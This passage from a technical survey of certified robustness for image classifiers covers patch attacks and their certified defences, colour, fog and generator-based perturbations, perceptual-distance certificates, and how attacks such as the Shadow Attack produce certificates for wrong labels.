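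A 5 by 5 patch on a colour image covers 25 pixels, or 75 values. If each value changes by the full range of 1, the change has L-infinity size 1, L0 size 25 (in pixels) and L2 size √75, or about 8.7. A patch over 2% of a 224 by 224 image covers about 3,000 values, so its L2 size can reach 55. These are the largest possible sizes, and the L2 maximums halve if every value under the patch starts at 0.5.

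The LipNeXt certificates on CIFAR-10 have L2 radii between 0.14 and 0.42, so the largest 5 by 5 patch change is at least 20 times too big. On ImageNet, the largest 2% patch change is 55 times too big for a radius of 1. As with one-pixel shifts, randomized smoothing cannot cover these changes by adding more noise, since σ would have to be at least 2.3 for the 5 by 5 patch and 14 for the 2% patch. An L-infinity certificate cannot usefully cover a change of size 1 either.

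### Testing Lp defences against glasses, stickers and patches

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether defences built for Lp changes also stop local ones. They used L-infinity adversarial training and randomized smoothing, the latter with noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and 1,000 noisy copies per image. They tested two networks. One recognised the faces of ten people in 224 by 224 pixel photographs, with 98.9% accuracy before any defence or attack. The other distinguished 16 kinds of American road sign in 32 by 32 pixel images, with 98.7% accuracy.

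The attack on faces added glasses to each photograph. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels, which allowed an L2 change of up to 99, and the attacker adjusted their colours in up to 300 gradient steps. Smoothed networks fell below 20% accuracy even under fairly weak versions of this attack, and strong versions often reduced it to almost zero. The most robust adversarially trained networks were less than 40% accurate under strong attacks, and they classified fewer than 70% of unaltered faces correctly.

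Smoothing helped more on road signs. Wu and colleagues added stickers to 40 images of stop signs, placing them where Eykholt and colleagues had. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network recognised 25% of the signs, the best adversarially trained network 42.5% and the best smoothed network 62.5%.

In a third test, they designed square patches to produce a chosen wrong class and placed them at random positions. The table gives accuracy in percent by the share of the image the patch covers. The smoothed networks use σ = 0.5.

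| Images and defence | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, undefended | 99 | 81 | 41 | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| Faces, adversarial training | 94 | 48 | 34 | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Faces, smoothing | 98 | 81 | 59 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| Faces, rectangle training | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 81 | 24 |
| Signs, undefended | 98 | 76 | 59 | 41 | 33 | 22 |
| Signs, adversarial training | 97 | 87 | 70 | 66 | 51 | 41 |
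| Signs, smoothing | 95 | 83 | 68 | 54 | 49 | 33 |
| Signs, rectangle training | 95 | 91 | 88 | 82 | 72 | 59 |

Wu and colleagues proposed a defence called rectangle training. For each training image, it finds where a grey rectangle most increases the network's error, then runs PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle. This also worked against stickers, with 90.5% accuracy on the attacked stop signs, but it provides no certificate.

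The Lp defences failed even though they were robust to Lp attacks. Under an L2 attack of size 3, a smoothed face network with σ = 1 kept 83% accuracy, while the undefended network dropped to 3%. Face networks given rectangle training had the opposite weakness, and an L-infinity attack of 8/255 reduced their accuracy to zero.

Wu and colleagues' results are direct evidence that smoothed classifiers fail under local changes. But they measured only accuracy, not how many of the wrong answers would have received a certificate. They also pasted the glasses and stickers into image files. A printed sticker has to work from several viewpoints, so real attacks would probably succeed less often.

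### Interval bounds for every position

Early defences against patches had no proofs of robustness, and attackers soon broke them. One defence dampened areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. It appeared to keep 78% accuracy on ImageNet against 42 by 42 patches. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that accuracy fell to 14% when the attack took the dampening into account.

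Chiang and colleagues then built the first certificate for patches. If the patch's position is known, the verifier uses interval bound propagation. It gives each value inside the patch the range from 0 to 1, keeps each value outside at its exact number, and passes these ranges through the network. If the position is unknown, the verifier repeats this for every place the patch could go. A 5 by 5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 28 × 28 = 784 places, and the image is certified only if the correct class is guaranteed the highest score in all of them.

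Checking every patch position is feasible during testing but takes too long during training. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their largest network this way would take almost 15 days, so they trained it on a few positions at a time. On MNIST, the method certified 91.6% of digits against 2 by 2 patches and 62.0% against 5 by 5 patches. They thought the method was unlikely to work on ImageNet.

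### Voting over image strips

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing by hiding pixels instead of adding noise. An earlier L0 defence classified many copies of an image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels. That earlier defence can certify against a 5 by 5 patch, which changes at most 25 pixels, but it performs poorly because it also guards against changes to any 25 scattered pixels.

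A copy is less likely to include part of the patch if it shows adjacent pixels instead of scattered ones. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 by 2 block. Levine and Feizi got their best results with vertical strips that run the full height of the image.

Suppose each strip is 4 pixels wide and the image is 32 pixels wide. A strip can start at any of the 32 columns, wrapping around at the right edge, so the network classifies 32 strips and each casts a vote. A patch 5 pixels wide in columns 10 to 14 touches the strips that start in columns 7 to 14. In general, a patch of width m touches

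m + s − 1

strips of width s, which here gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The attacker can control those eight votes but none of the others.

If 25 strips vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", the worst attack moves eight votes from cat to dog. Cat still wins 17 to 15, so the image gets a certificate. If the vote is 23 to 9, the same attack makes it 15 to 17, so the image gets no certificate. Each moved vote reduces the lead by two, so the lead has to be at least 2 × 8 = 16. At exactly 16, the worst case is a tie, which the method breaks using a fixed order of the classes.

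The network can classify all 32 strips, so the vote count is exact and the certificate can't be wrong because of sampling error. It can't cover patches 14 or more pixels wide, however, because a patch that wide touches at least 17 of the 32 strips and could overturn even a unanimous vote.

The patch's height does not matter, because each strip spans the whole height of the image. The certificate in the example therefore covers any change within five neighbouring columns. A horizontal line one pixel high and 25 pixels long has the same area as the square patch, but it touches 28 strips.

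### Double masking

Voting over strips limits accuracy because no strip shows a whole object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead covers the patch and leaves most of the image visible. Since the patch's location is unknown, the defence uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it lies.

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the masked images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
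2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose answer differs from the majority. Add every mask in the set to it as a second mask, one at a time, and classify the results.
3. If all these second-round answers match the dissenting answer, return it.
4. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The proof requires the network to classify the unpatched image correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch, at least one first-round mask covers it completely and gives the correct label, so the first-round labels cannot all be the same wrong one. A wrong dissenting label fails the second round because some second mask covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is among the dissenters, and it passes the second round because the first mask already covers the patch.

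For a 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image, the formula of Xiang and colleagues gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, spaced at most 33 pixels apart. Two masks can hide up to 16% of the image. Certifying one image requires classifying it under each of the 36 masks and each of their 630 pairs.

Xiang and colleagues compared their method with earlier certificates on patches covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image (5 by 5 pixels) and 2% of an ImageNet image. BagCert, from *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), trains a network for patches of varying size and proportions and certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in only 43 seconds.

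| Certificate | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8 | 30.8 | – | – |
| Votes over strips | 83.9 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| BagCert | 86.0 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 22.7 |
| Double masking | 98.7 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 62.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from the network. Double masking works with any classifier, and the last row uses a large pretrained vision transformer, while voting over strips and BagCert need networks that process small parts of an image. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), strong patch certificates take 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network.

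### Results from 2025 and 2026

Double masking remains the standard of comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to images with several labels, calls it the state of the art for images with one label. *CertMask* (2025) uses it as the main baseline and tries to reach the same guarantee with one round of masking.

Some newer work certifies a weaker property. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right class stays among the network's top k answers. With a patch size of 96 pixels, it still certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) addresses certified detection, where the defence must raise an alarm but need not recover the right answer. Xiang and colleagues found that an older detection method certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images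 against patches covering 2% of the image. An attacker can make such a system raise alarms constantly, which is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

A test on German traffic signs shows how much these certificates depend on training. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), double masking with two normally trained networks certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the image, because the networks misclassified masked signs. Training the networks to handle masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since Xiang and colleagues had already trained their own networks on images with blanked-out squares. The test used 2,000 images and one training run per network.

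Accuracy under an actual patch attack rose much less, from 72.8% to 80.9% for one network and from 74.6% to 85.7% for the other. The patch targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed against the defence might reduce accuracy more.

### Patches that break the assumptions

A patch certificate removes the limit on pixel values but fixes the size, shape and number of patches in advance. In *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) call it impractical to assume that a defender knows the patch's size. In the masking example above, one extra pixel of patch width voids the proof. The first mask covers columns 0 to 63 and the second covers columns 33 to 96, so no mask hides a patch 33 pixels wide that starts in column 32.

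A defender can assume a larger patch, but the masks must then be larger too, and they hide more of the object. With the number of masks fixed at 36, double masking certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, 46.1% against patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% against patches of 112 by 112. Rectangle training has no certificate, and its accuracy can drop sharply when the patch is much larger than expected. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier with rectangles covering about 10% of each face, and its accuracy fell from 97% with a 15% patch to 24% with a 25% patch.

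Changing a patch's shape can also lower certified accuracy. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained against square patches and recomputed the certificates for other shapes with the same number of pixels. For 25 pixels on MNIST, certified accuracy was 59.7% for squares and 32.4% for straight lines. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell much less, from 30.3% to 29.0%.

Double masking can handle more patch shapes or more patches if the defender adds the necessary masks. Xiang and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 images per dataset.

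| Attack covered by the certificate | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of pixels | 92.6 | 68.2 |
| Any one rectangle, 1% of pixels | 82.6 | 49.8 |
| One square, 2% of pixels | 91.2 | 63.2 |
| Two squares, 1% of pixels each | 76.6 | 45.8 |

The number of mask combinations to check also grows quickly with the number of patches. Certifying against two patches requires the network to be right under every set of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 sets of four, compared with 630 pairs. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that the disturbed areas in medical images may be irregular, overlapping or spread over several regions, which does not fit the assumptions behind voting over strips.

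An attack that breaks a certificate's assumptions can still fail. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried scattered stickers like those Eykholt and colleagues had used, which a single mask may not be able to cover. Double masking still classified the images correctly, because covering some of the stickers was enough to stop the attack from working.

He and colleagues designed a patch that still causes a wrong answer when partly covered. Their method spreads the changed pixels widely over the image and randomly blanks out parts of the image while optimising those pixels. They report that these patches fool the double-masking defence both in image files and when printed. The attacker needs full access to the network but no knowledge of the defence.

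Some of the misclassified images received certificates. In use, double masking has no true label to check against, so it takes agreement among all the masked copies as a sign that the answer is robust. This test is reasonable for a patch that fits under one mask, because at least one copy has no changed pixels. A widely spread patch leaves changed pixels in every copy, so all the copies can agree on the same wrong class. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that may already contain a patch when they reach the classifier.

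## Changes of colour, lighting and appearance

Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter. This change has an L2 size of 5.5 because the image has 3,072 values, while the LipNeXt certificates for CIFAR-10 cover changes with an L2 size of at most 0.42. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the same brightening has an L2 size of 39. Changes that are large in pixel values but preserve the meaning of the image are called semantic perturbations. They include shifts of colour and lighting, fog, altered textures and edits made with image generators.

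There is no standard number for how foggy a street looks, as there is for the angle of a rotation or the width of a patch. To attack a classifier with fog or certify it against fog, researchers must first choose a way of producing the fog, and their result holds only for fog produced that way.

### Certified models in fog and low contrast

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Software applies the corruption to each image, and no attacker searches for the worst case.

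The test measures the average certified radius, counting each misclassified image as zero. The average falls when the model makes more mistakes or when its votes become less one-sided. At the noise level used here, σ = 0.25, it could not exceed about 0.95. The table shows results for the standard training method of Cohen and colleagues and for FourierMix, which Sun and colleagues designed to reduce the damage.

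| Corruption | Standard training | FourierMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.528 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.524 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.517 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.477 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.432 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.464 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.275 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.220 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.363 | 0.460 |

Fog reduces the average radius of the standard model by 59%, and the change of contrast by 70%. The average radius falls more on ImageNet, from 0.600 on clean images to 0.256 on corrupted ones. Models trained with SmoothAdv and MACER, which are more advanced training methods for smoothed models, have larger radii on clean CIFAR-10 images but show the same sharp drop.

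Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Fog and contrast changes alter an image gradually over wide areas (low frequency), while noise and JPEG compression alter fine detail (high frequency). Most of the variation in a natural image is low-frequency, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Relative to the image, the noise used in training therefore mainly disturbs fine detail, so training exposes the model to little gradual change.

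To check this, they added a single wave pattern of L2 size 4 to each test image. Broad waves always pushed the average certified radius below 0.3, while fine ripples of the same L2 size reduced it much less. So outside the certified ball, the L2 size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it does. The Shadow Attack, which the next section covers, also relies on smooth changes of colour.

Uncertified models built to handle corruption kept consistently high accuracy on all the corrupted images, so the images are not simply too hard to recognise. FourierMix trains the smoothed model on images with randomly altered frequencies and penalises it when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. Much of the benefit comes from the penalty. On ImageNet, a consistency penalty without the altered images raised the average radius on corrupted images from 0.256 to 0.395, and the full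 method reached 0.397.

These are direct measurements on certified models, but an average radius does not show how many foggy images the model misclassified. A certificate issued for a foggy image covers only small further changes to that image, and does not guarantee that the model gives the same answer without the fog.

### What an attacker searches over

An attacker can also search for a change of appearance that fools the model. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shift the hue and saturation of an image without changing its value (the brightness of the strongest colour channel). According to Mohapatra and colleagues, the attack makes full use of hue but changes saturation only slightly. Outlines and shading survive, so the object should still be recognisable in odd colours.

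Bhattad and colleagues (2020) recolour parts of an image separately. They search over the colour hints given to an existing colourisation network, which is supposed to keep the result plausible. They also designed an attack that alters texture instead of colour. Natural Color Fool, a later method, divides the image into segments and recolours each one with colours that regions of the same kind have in a large collection of photographs.

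More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Such a model can represent an image as a latent code, a shorter list of numbers from which it reconstructs the image. The attacker searches over codes close to the original image's code. The generator is supposed to keep the result realistic, and some attacks add further constraints. DiffAttack, for example, uses the generator's attention maps to preserve the scene's layout.

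### Whether people notice

All these attacks depend on people seeing nothing wrong with the altered image, or at least still giving it the same label. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether people notice. Each of 346 participants rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task.

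The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 network that was adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 but has no robustness certificate. Participants saw only altered images that had fooled this network.

| Attack | Images that fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Recolouring (Bhattad) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
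| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two mean ratings differed by no more than 0.2 points. All six attacks exceeded that limit. AdvPP had the smallest gap, at 1.1 points, but it rarely fooled the network. The most successful attack, Natural Color Fool, was also the easiest to spot.

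The attacks may have looked worse than usual because of the choice of network. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that an attacker must make heavier changes to fool a robustly trained network than to fool the weaker networks used in the original papers.

The ratings refute the claim that the changes are invisible, but they do not measure how often people would label an image differently. People can see that a stop sign has stickers on it and still read it as a stop sign. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that people give it the same label as the original, but participants rated only whether each picture looked modified. The assumption that people would keep the original label seems least safe for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. If people would label such an image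 differently, the network's new answer may not be a mistake.

### Turning a colour shift into a single input

Some colour changes follow an exact formula that a verifier can use. As with rotation, an L-infinity verifier alone certifies very little, so Mohapatra and colleagues' tool, Semantify-NN, again adds a layer in front of the network.

1. Describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which the method measures from 0 to 6 instead of 0° to 360°.
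2. Treat the shift of hue, ε, as the only unknown, and write each pixel's red, green and blue values as functions of ε.
3. Build these functions from ReLUs and place them in front of the classifier as an extra layer.
4. Give the combined network to an ordinary verifier, with ε as its only input.

The third step is possible because each colour value follows straight lines as the hue moves round the wheel. At hue h, the red value of a pixel is m + d × r(h), where m is the smallest of its three colour values, d is the difference between the largest and the smallest, and

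r(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

A yellowish pixel with hue 1.2, m = 0.2 and d = 0.5 has r = 0.8, so its red value is 0.6. If the hue shifts by between 0 and 0.3, r can fall as low as 0.5 and the red value as low as 0.45, while green and blue stay at 0.7 and 0.2. The verifier computes this range for every pixel from the same ε.

Changes in brightness and contrast need two inputs. The layer multiplies each pixel by one input, adds the other, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1, which again requires only ReLUs.

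Splitting the range of ε into smaller intervals again tightens the bounds. The table gives the average certified shift for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a small fully connected one on German traffic signs. The last column shows the average smallest shift that fooled the network in a grid search, so the true limit lies between the last two columns. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

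| Change and dataset | L-infinity verifier alone | With added layer | With layer and splitting | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10 | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue, traffic signs | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Saturation, traffic signs | 0.010 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
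| Lightness, traffic signs | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The certificates are close to the best possible for these networks, but the figures make the networks look somewhat better than they are. For each of the 200 test images, the verifier ruled out only one randomly chosen wrong class, and the shift that is safe against all wrong classes can be smaller. Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also have only 60–70% accuracy on unmodified images. The hue certificates apply only when all pixels shift by the same amount, so they do not cover an attack like that of Bhattad and colleagues, which recolours each region differently.

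A wide certified range is not always desirable. A hue shift of 139° turns red into a bluish green, and colour carries part of a traffic sign's meaning.

For larger networks, randomized smoothing can use random changes of lighting, as TSS does with brightness. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to combinations of changes where applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a single change of the same kind. For example, raising the contrast by a factor of 1.2 and then by 1.1 is the same as raising it by 1.32. The method bounds how fast the winning class can lose votes as the change grows. It adds up these maximum losses along the path from the original image to the altered one, and certifies the image if the class would still have more than half the votes at the end.

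On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 69% of images against brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, compared with 68% for TSS. A shift of 0.4 in every pixel value has an L2 size of 155. They also certified 68% against contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, and 66% against gamma correction (raising each pixel value to a power) with exponents from 1 to 2.

The bound for brightness changes has an exact formula, which reduces to that of Cohen and colleagues. For more complicated changes, the method estimates the bound from samples, so the certificate also depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Brightness shifts add up exactly only if no pixel reaches the limits of black or white. For example, brightening by 0.4 turns values of 0.7 and 0.9 both into 1, and darkening by 0.4 afterwards does not restore them.

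### Paths through an image generator

No simple formula turns a clear street into a foggy one or a neutral face into a smiling one, but an image generator can produce these changes. Moving the generator's latent code in a suitable direction thickens the fog or widens the smile, and a verifier can then certify every image along that path. ApproxLine (Mirman and colleagues, 2021) and GCERT (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) both work this way.

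The two-pixel network from the first section shows how this works. Its margin is 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and at the input (0.8, 0.2) its certified L-infinity radius is 0.175. Suppose a generator has one latent number t, which stands for the thickness of the fog, and produces the image

(0.8 − 0.4t, 0.2 + 0.1t).

The difference between the pixels is 0.6 − 0.5t, so the margin is 0.7 − t. The network keeps its answer for every t below 0.7. Near that limit, the first pixel has changed by almost 0.28, which puts the image well outside the certified ball. The verifier can certify this larger change because it checks one line of images instead of a whole box.

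Real generators and classifiers have many layers, but if they use only ReLUs and linear operations, they still turn a straight line of latent codes into a path of straight pieces with a finite number of corners. The margin between two classes changes linearly along each piece, so if it is positive at every corner and at both ends, it is positive along the entire path. Large networks can produce so many corners that verifiers have to approximate.

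Such a proof covers only the images that the generator produces, and real fog may look different. It may hide distant objects completely, while the generator only makes the picture paler. The method also needs a latent code for a real photograph before it can start. If the generator cannot reproduce the photograph exactly from that code, the certificate applies to the imperfect copy. Making the generator more faithful takes data, and Yang, Montague and colleagues object in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) that these methods need many training images for each kind of change.

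Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certify a region of latent codes instead of a line. They add Gaussian noise to the code, generate an image from each noisy copy, and take a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. The radius formula for randomized smoothing then applies, but the radius is a distance between latent codes and does not correspond to a fixed distance in pixels.

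They also certify changes to named concepts. Their generator has an internal layer that marks visual attributes as present or absent, using 15 attributes for a dataset of 200 bird species. The method flips each attribute at random with a fixed probability, such as 10%, generates the image, and again takes a vote. If an attacker changes one attribute, its original state appears in 10% of the samples instead of 90%. In the worst case, most of the winning class's votes come from samples with the attribute in its original state. A vote share of 95% would then fall to 55%, which is enough for a certificate, but a share of 94% would fall to 46%, which is not.

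Zhang and colleagues compared standard classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes and then derive the class from them. Neither type was consistently more robust, and different tasks on the same dataset gave opposite results. In tests without certificates on the bird images, the concept bottleneck model's prediction changed more often than the standard classifier's at every perturbation strength, but only the difference for five flipped attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

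The experiments used only generated images on which both classifiers agreed, with their shared answer as the correct label. They therefore measure whether an answer stays the same, even if the correct answer has changed. A bird with five of its 15 attributes changed, for example, may well belong to another species.

### Describing the change in words

Yang and colleagues avoid training a generator by using a vision-language model. Such a model turns images and texts into embeddings, which are vectors of length 1, and assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar embedding. Their method works entirely with embeddings.

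1. Write one text for the original appearance and one for the target, such as "A photo of a gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza."
2. Find the plane that contains both text embeddings, and choose two perpendicular directions of length 1 in it, e₁ and e₂.
3. Split the image embedding into a part in this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ perpendicular to it.
4. Rotate the part in the plane towards the target and keep the remainder fixed. At angle φ, the new embedding is r(cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥.
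5. Calculate the angles at which the most similar class changes.

The last step needs no approximation, because the difference between two classes' scores follows a sine wave plus a constant as φ changes. The difference normally crosses zero at most twice in a full turn, and a formula gives the crossing points. These points divide the turn into intervals, each with a known predicted class. For one photograph of gyoza, the prediction stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". Towards "soft", it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63 of the way.

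This certificate needs no extra training data and works for any change that a short text can describe. But the proof starts from the embedding, which is the image encoder's output, so it does not rule out a small change to the photograph's pixels that moves the embedding somewhere else entirely. It also assumes that a real photograph of a triangular gyoza would have an embedding on the calculated path. Yang and colleagues report that their transformations match the intended changes on both generated and real images, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

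### Distances learned from human judgements

Another option is to keep the ball but measure distance in a way closer to human perception. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, passes two images through a fixed neural network and compares the network's internal features at each position. Its designers set the weight of each feature using people's judgements of which images look alike.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, gave what they believe are the first certificates for this distance. Their classifier stores several prototypes for each class and gives an image the class of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance a and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance b, the certified radius is at least

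(b − a)/2.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Moving the image by a distance s brings it at most s closer to a wrong prototype and at most s further from the right one, so the difference between the two distances shrinks by at most 2s. If the image starts 0.5 from the right prototype and 0.9 from the nearest wrong one, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the classification, whether it affects colour, texture or position.

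Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, but it had no certificate. Voráček and Hein later reported a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that was higher than that network's accuracy under actual attacks measured by the same distance.

Here the guarantee depends on how well AlexNet, the fixed network, matches human vision. Two different images can have an LPIPS distance of zero if AlexNet's features do not distinguish them. The certificate then requires both to have the same label, even if people would label them differently.

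Fazlija and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about automatic similarity measures. They compared people's ratings with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. Even TOPIQ, the most consistent measure, rarely correlated above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three of the six attacks the correlation was close to zero.

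## Misclassified images that receive strong certificates

When a certified classifier receives a foggy or recoloured photograph, the certifier has no access to the original, so it computes a certified ball around the altered one. If the classifier gives the same wrong label to the altered photograph and everything nearby, the certifier issues a valid certificate for that wrong label. If an attacker caused the misclassification, the result is a spoofed certificate.

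A spoofed certificate is true, because the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a different problem, in which bugs make a certifier approve inputs at which the model is not robust.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, although researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree if the classifier labels the starting image correctly, which researchers can check on a test set but users usually cannot. If the starting image is already an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different label may be a harmless image that the classifier labels correctly.

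Cullen and colleagues give the example of a random classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image, even pure noise, a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.34. On CIFAR-10, nine out of ten of these certificates would be for the wrong label. The researchers conclude that a certificate alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image.

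That conclusion is right about what the proof guarantees, but a certificate can still be useful statistical evidence. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. For ordinary images, a certified answer may therefore be more likely to be correct. However, an attacker can look for images that are certified but misclassified.

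Smoothed classifiers also make many stable mistakes without an attack. Using 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier returned the right label for 65% of images, returned a wrong one for 23%, and abstained on the rest. About a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Almost all the wrong answers matched the majority label over 100,000 copies, so more sampling would not have corrected them. The classifier returned labels without radii in this test, so the results do not show how many of the wrong answers would have received certificates.

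The usual benchmark scores do not show this either, because misclassified images add nothing to certified accuracy or to the average certified radius. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show that a classifier that always gives the same answer can achieve an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough noisy copies of each image. They compare it with a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image, on a dataset with two equally common classes. With σ = 1 and 200 copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.913 against 0.909. It stays ahead with any larger number of copies, even though it misclassifies half the dataset.

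Some papers build correctness into the definition of robustness. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) defines the robust radius as the largest distance within which the prediction is correct and constant, and calls the smoothing radius a lower bound on it. The bound fails for a misclassified image, which may have a positive smoothing radius even though its prediction is already wrong. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a text as toxic or safe only if every allowed change leaves it on the correct side of the decision boundary. Developers can check this condition on labelled test data, but not on a new text whose true label they don't know.

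### How far the attacker has to move the image

Suppose the original image has a certified radius r for the right label, and the altered image has a certified radius r′ for a wrong one. The two balls cannot overlap, because the classifier would have to give two labels to any image in both. The altered image must therefore lie at least

r + r′

from the original. With radii of 0.47 and 0.65, for example, the attacker must change the image by at least 1.12 in L2 distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, this is about five of the 255 brightness steps if the change is spread evenly over all the values.

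Spoofing a certificate therefore always requires changing the original image by more than its certified radius. The change can still look small because these radii are small.

### The Shadow Attack

An ordinary attack limits the size of the change, which often leaves the image close to the decision boundary. The classifier labels noisy copies of such an image inconsistently, so it either certifies a small radius or abstains. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed the Shadow Attack, described in *Breaking certified defenses*, to push the image further into the wrong class. The attack allows changes with a large Lp norm but penalises features that would make them conspicuous.

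For each wrong class c, the attack looks for the change δ that minimises

L(x + δ, c) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

Against randomized smoothing, L is the network's average loss for class c over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. It is low only if the network confidently assigns class c to nearly all of them, which also produces a large certified radius. C measures the average size of the change in each colour channel. TV, the total variation, measures how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises roughness. D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so it penalises shifts of colour. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ weight these penalties. The attacker takes 300 gradient steps for each class and keeps the best result.

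Darkening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 5.5, but its TV and D are both zero. Darkening and brightening alternate pixels by 0.1 gives the same L2 size and C but a large TV. The attack therefore favours smooth shading over noise.

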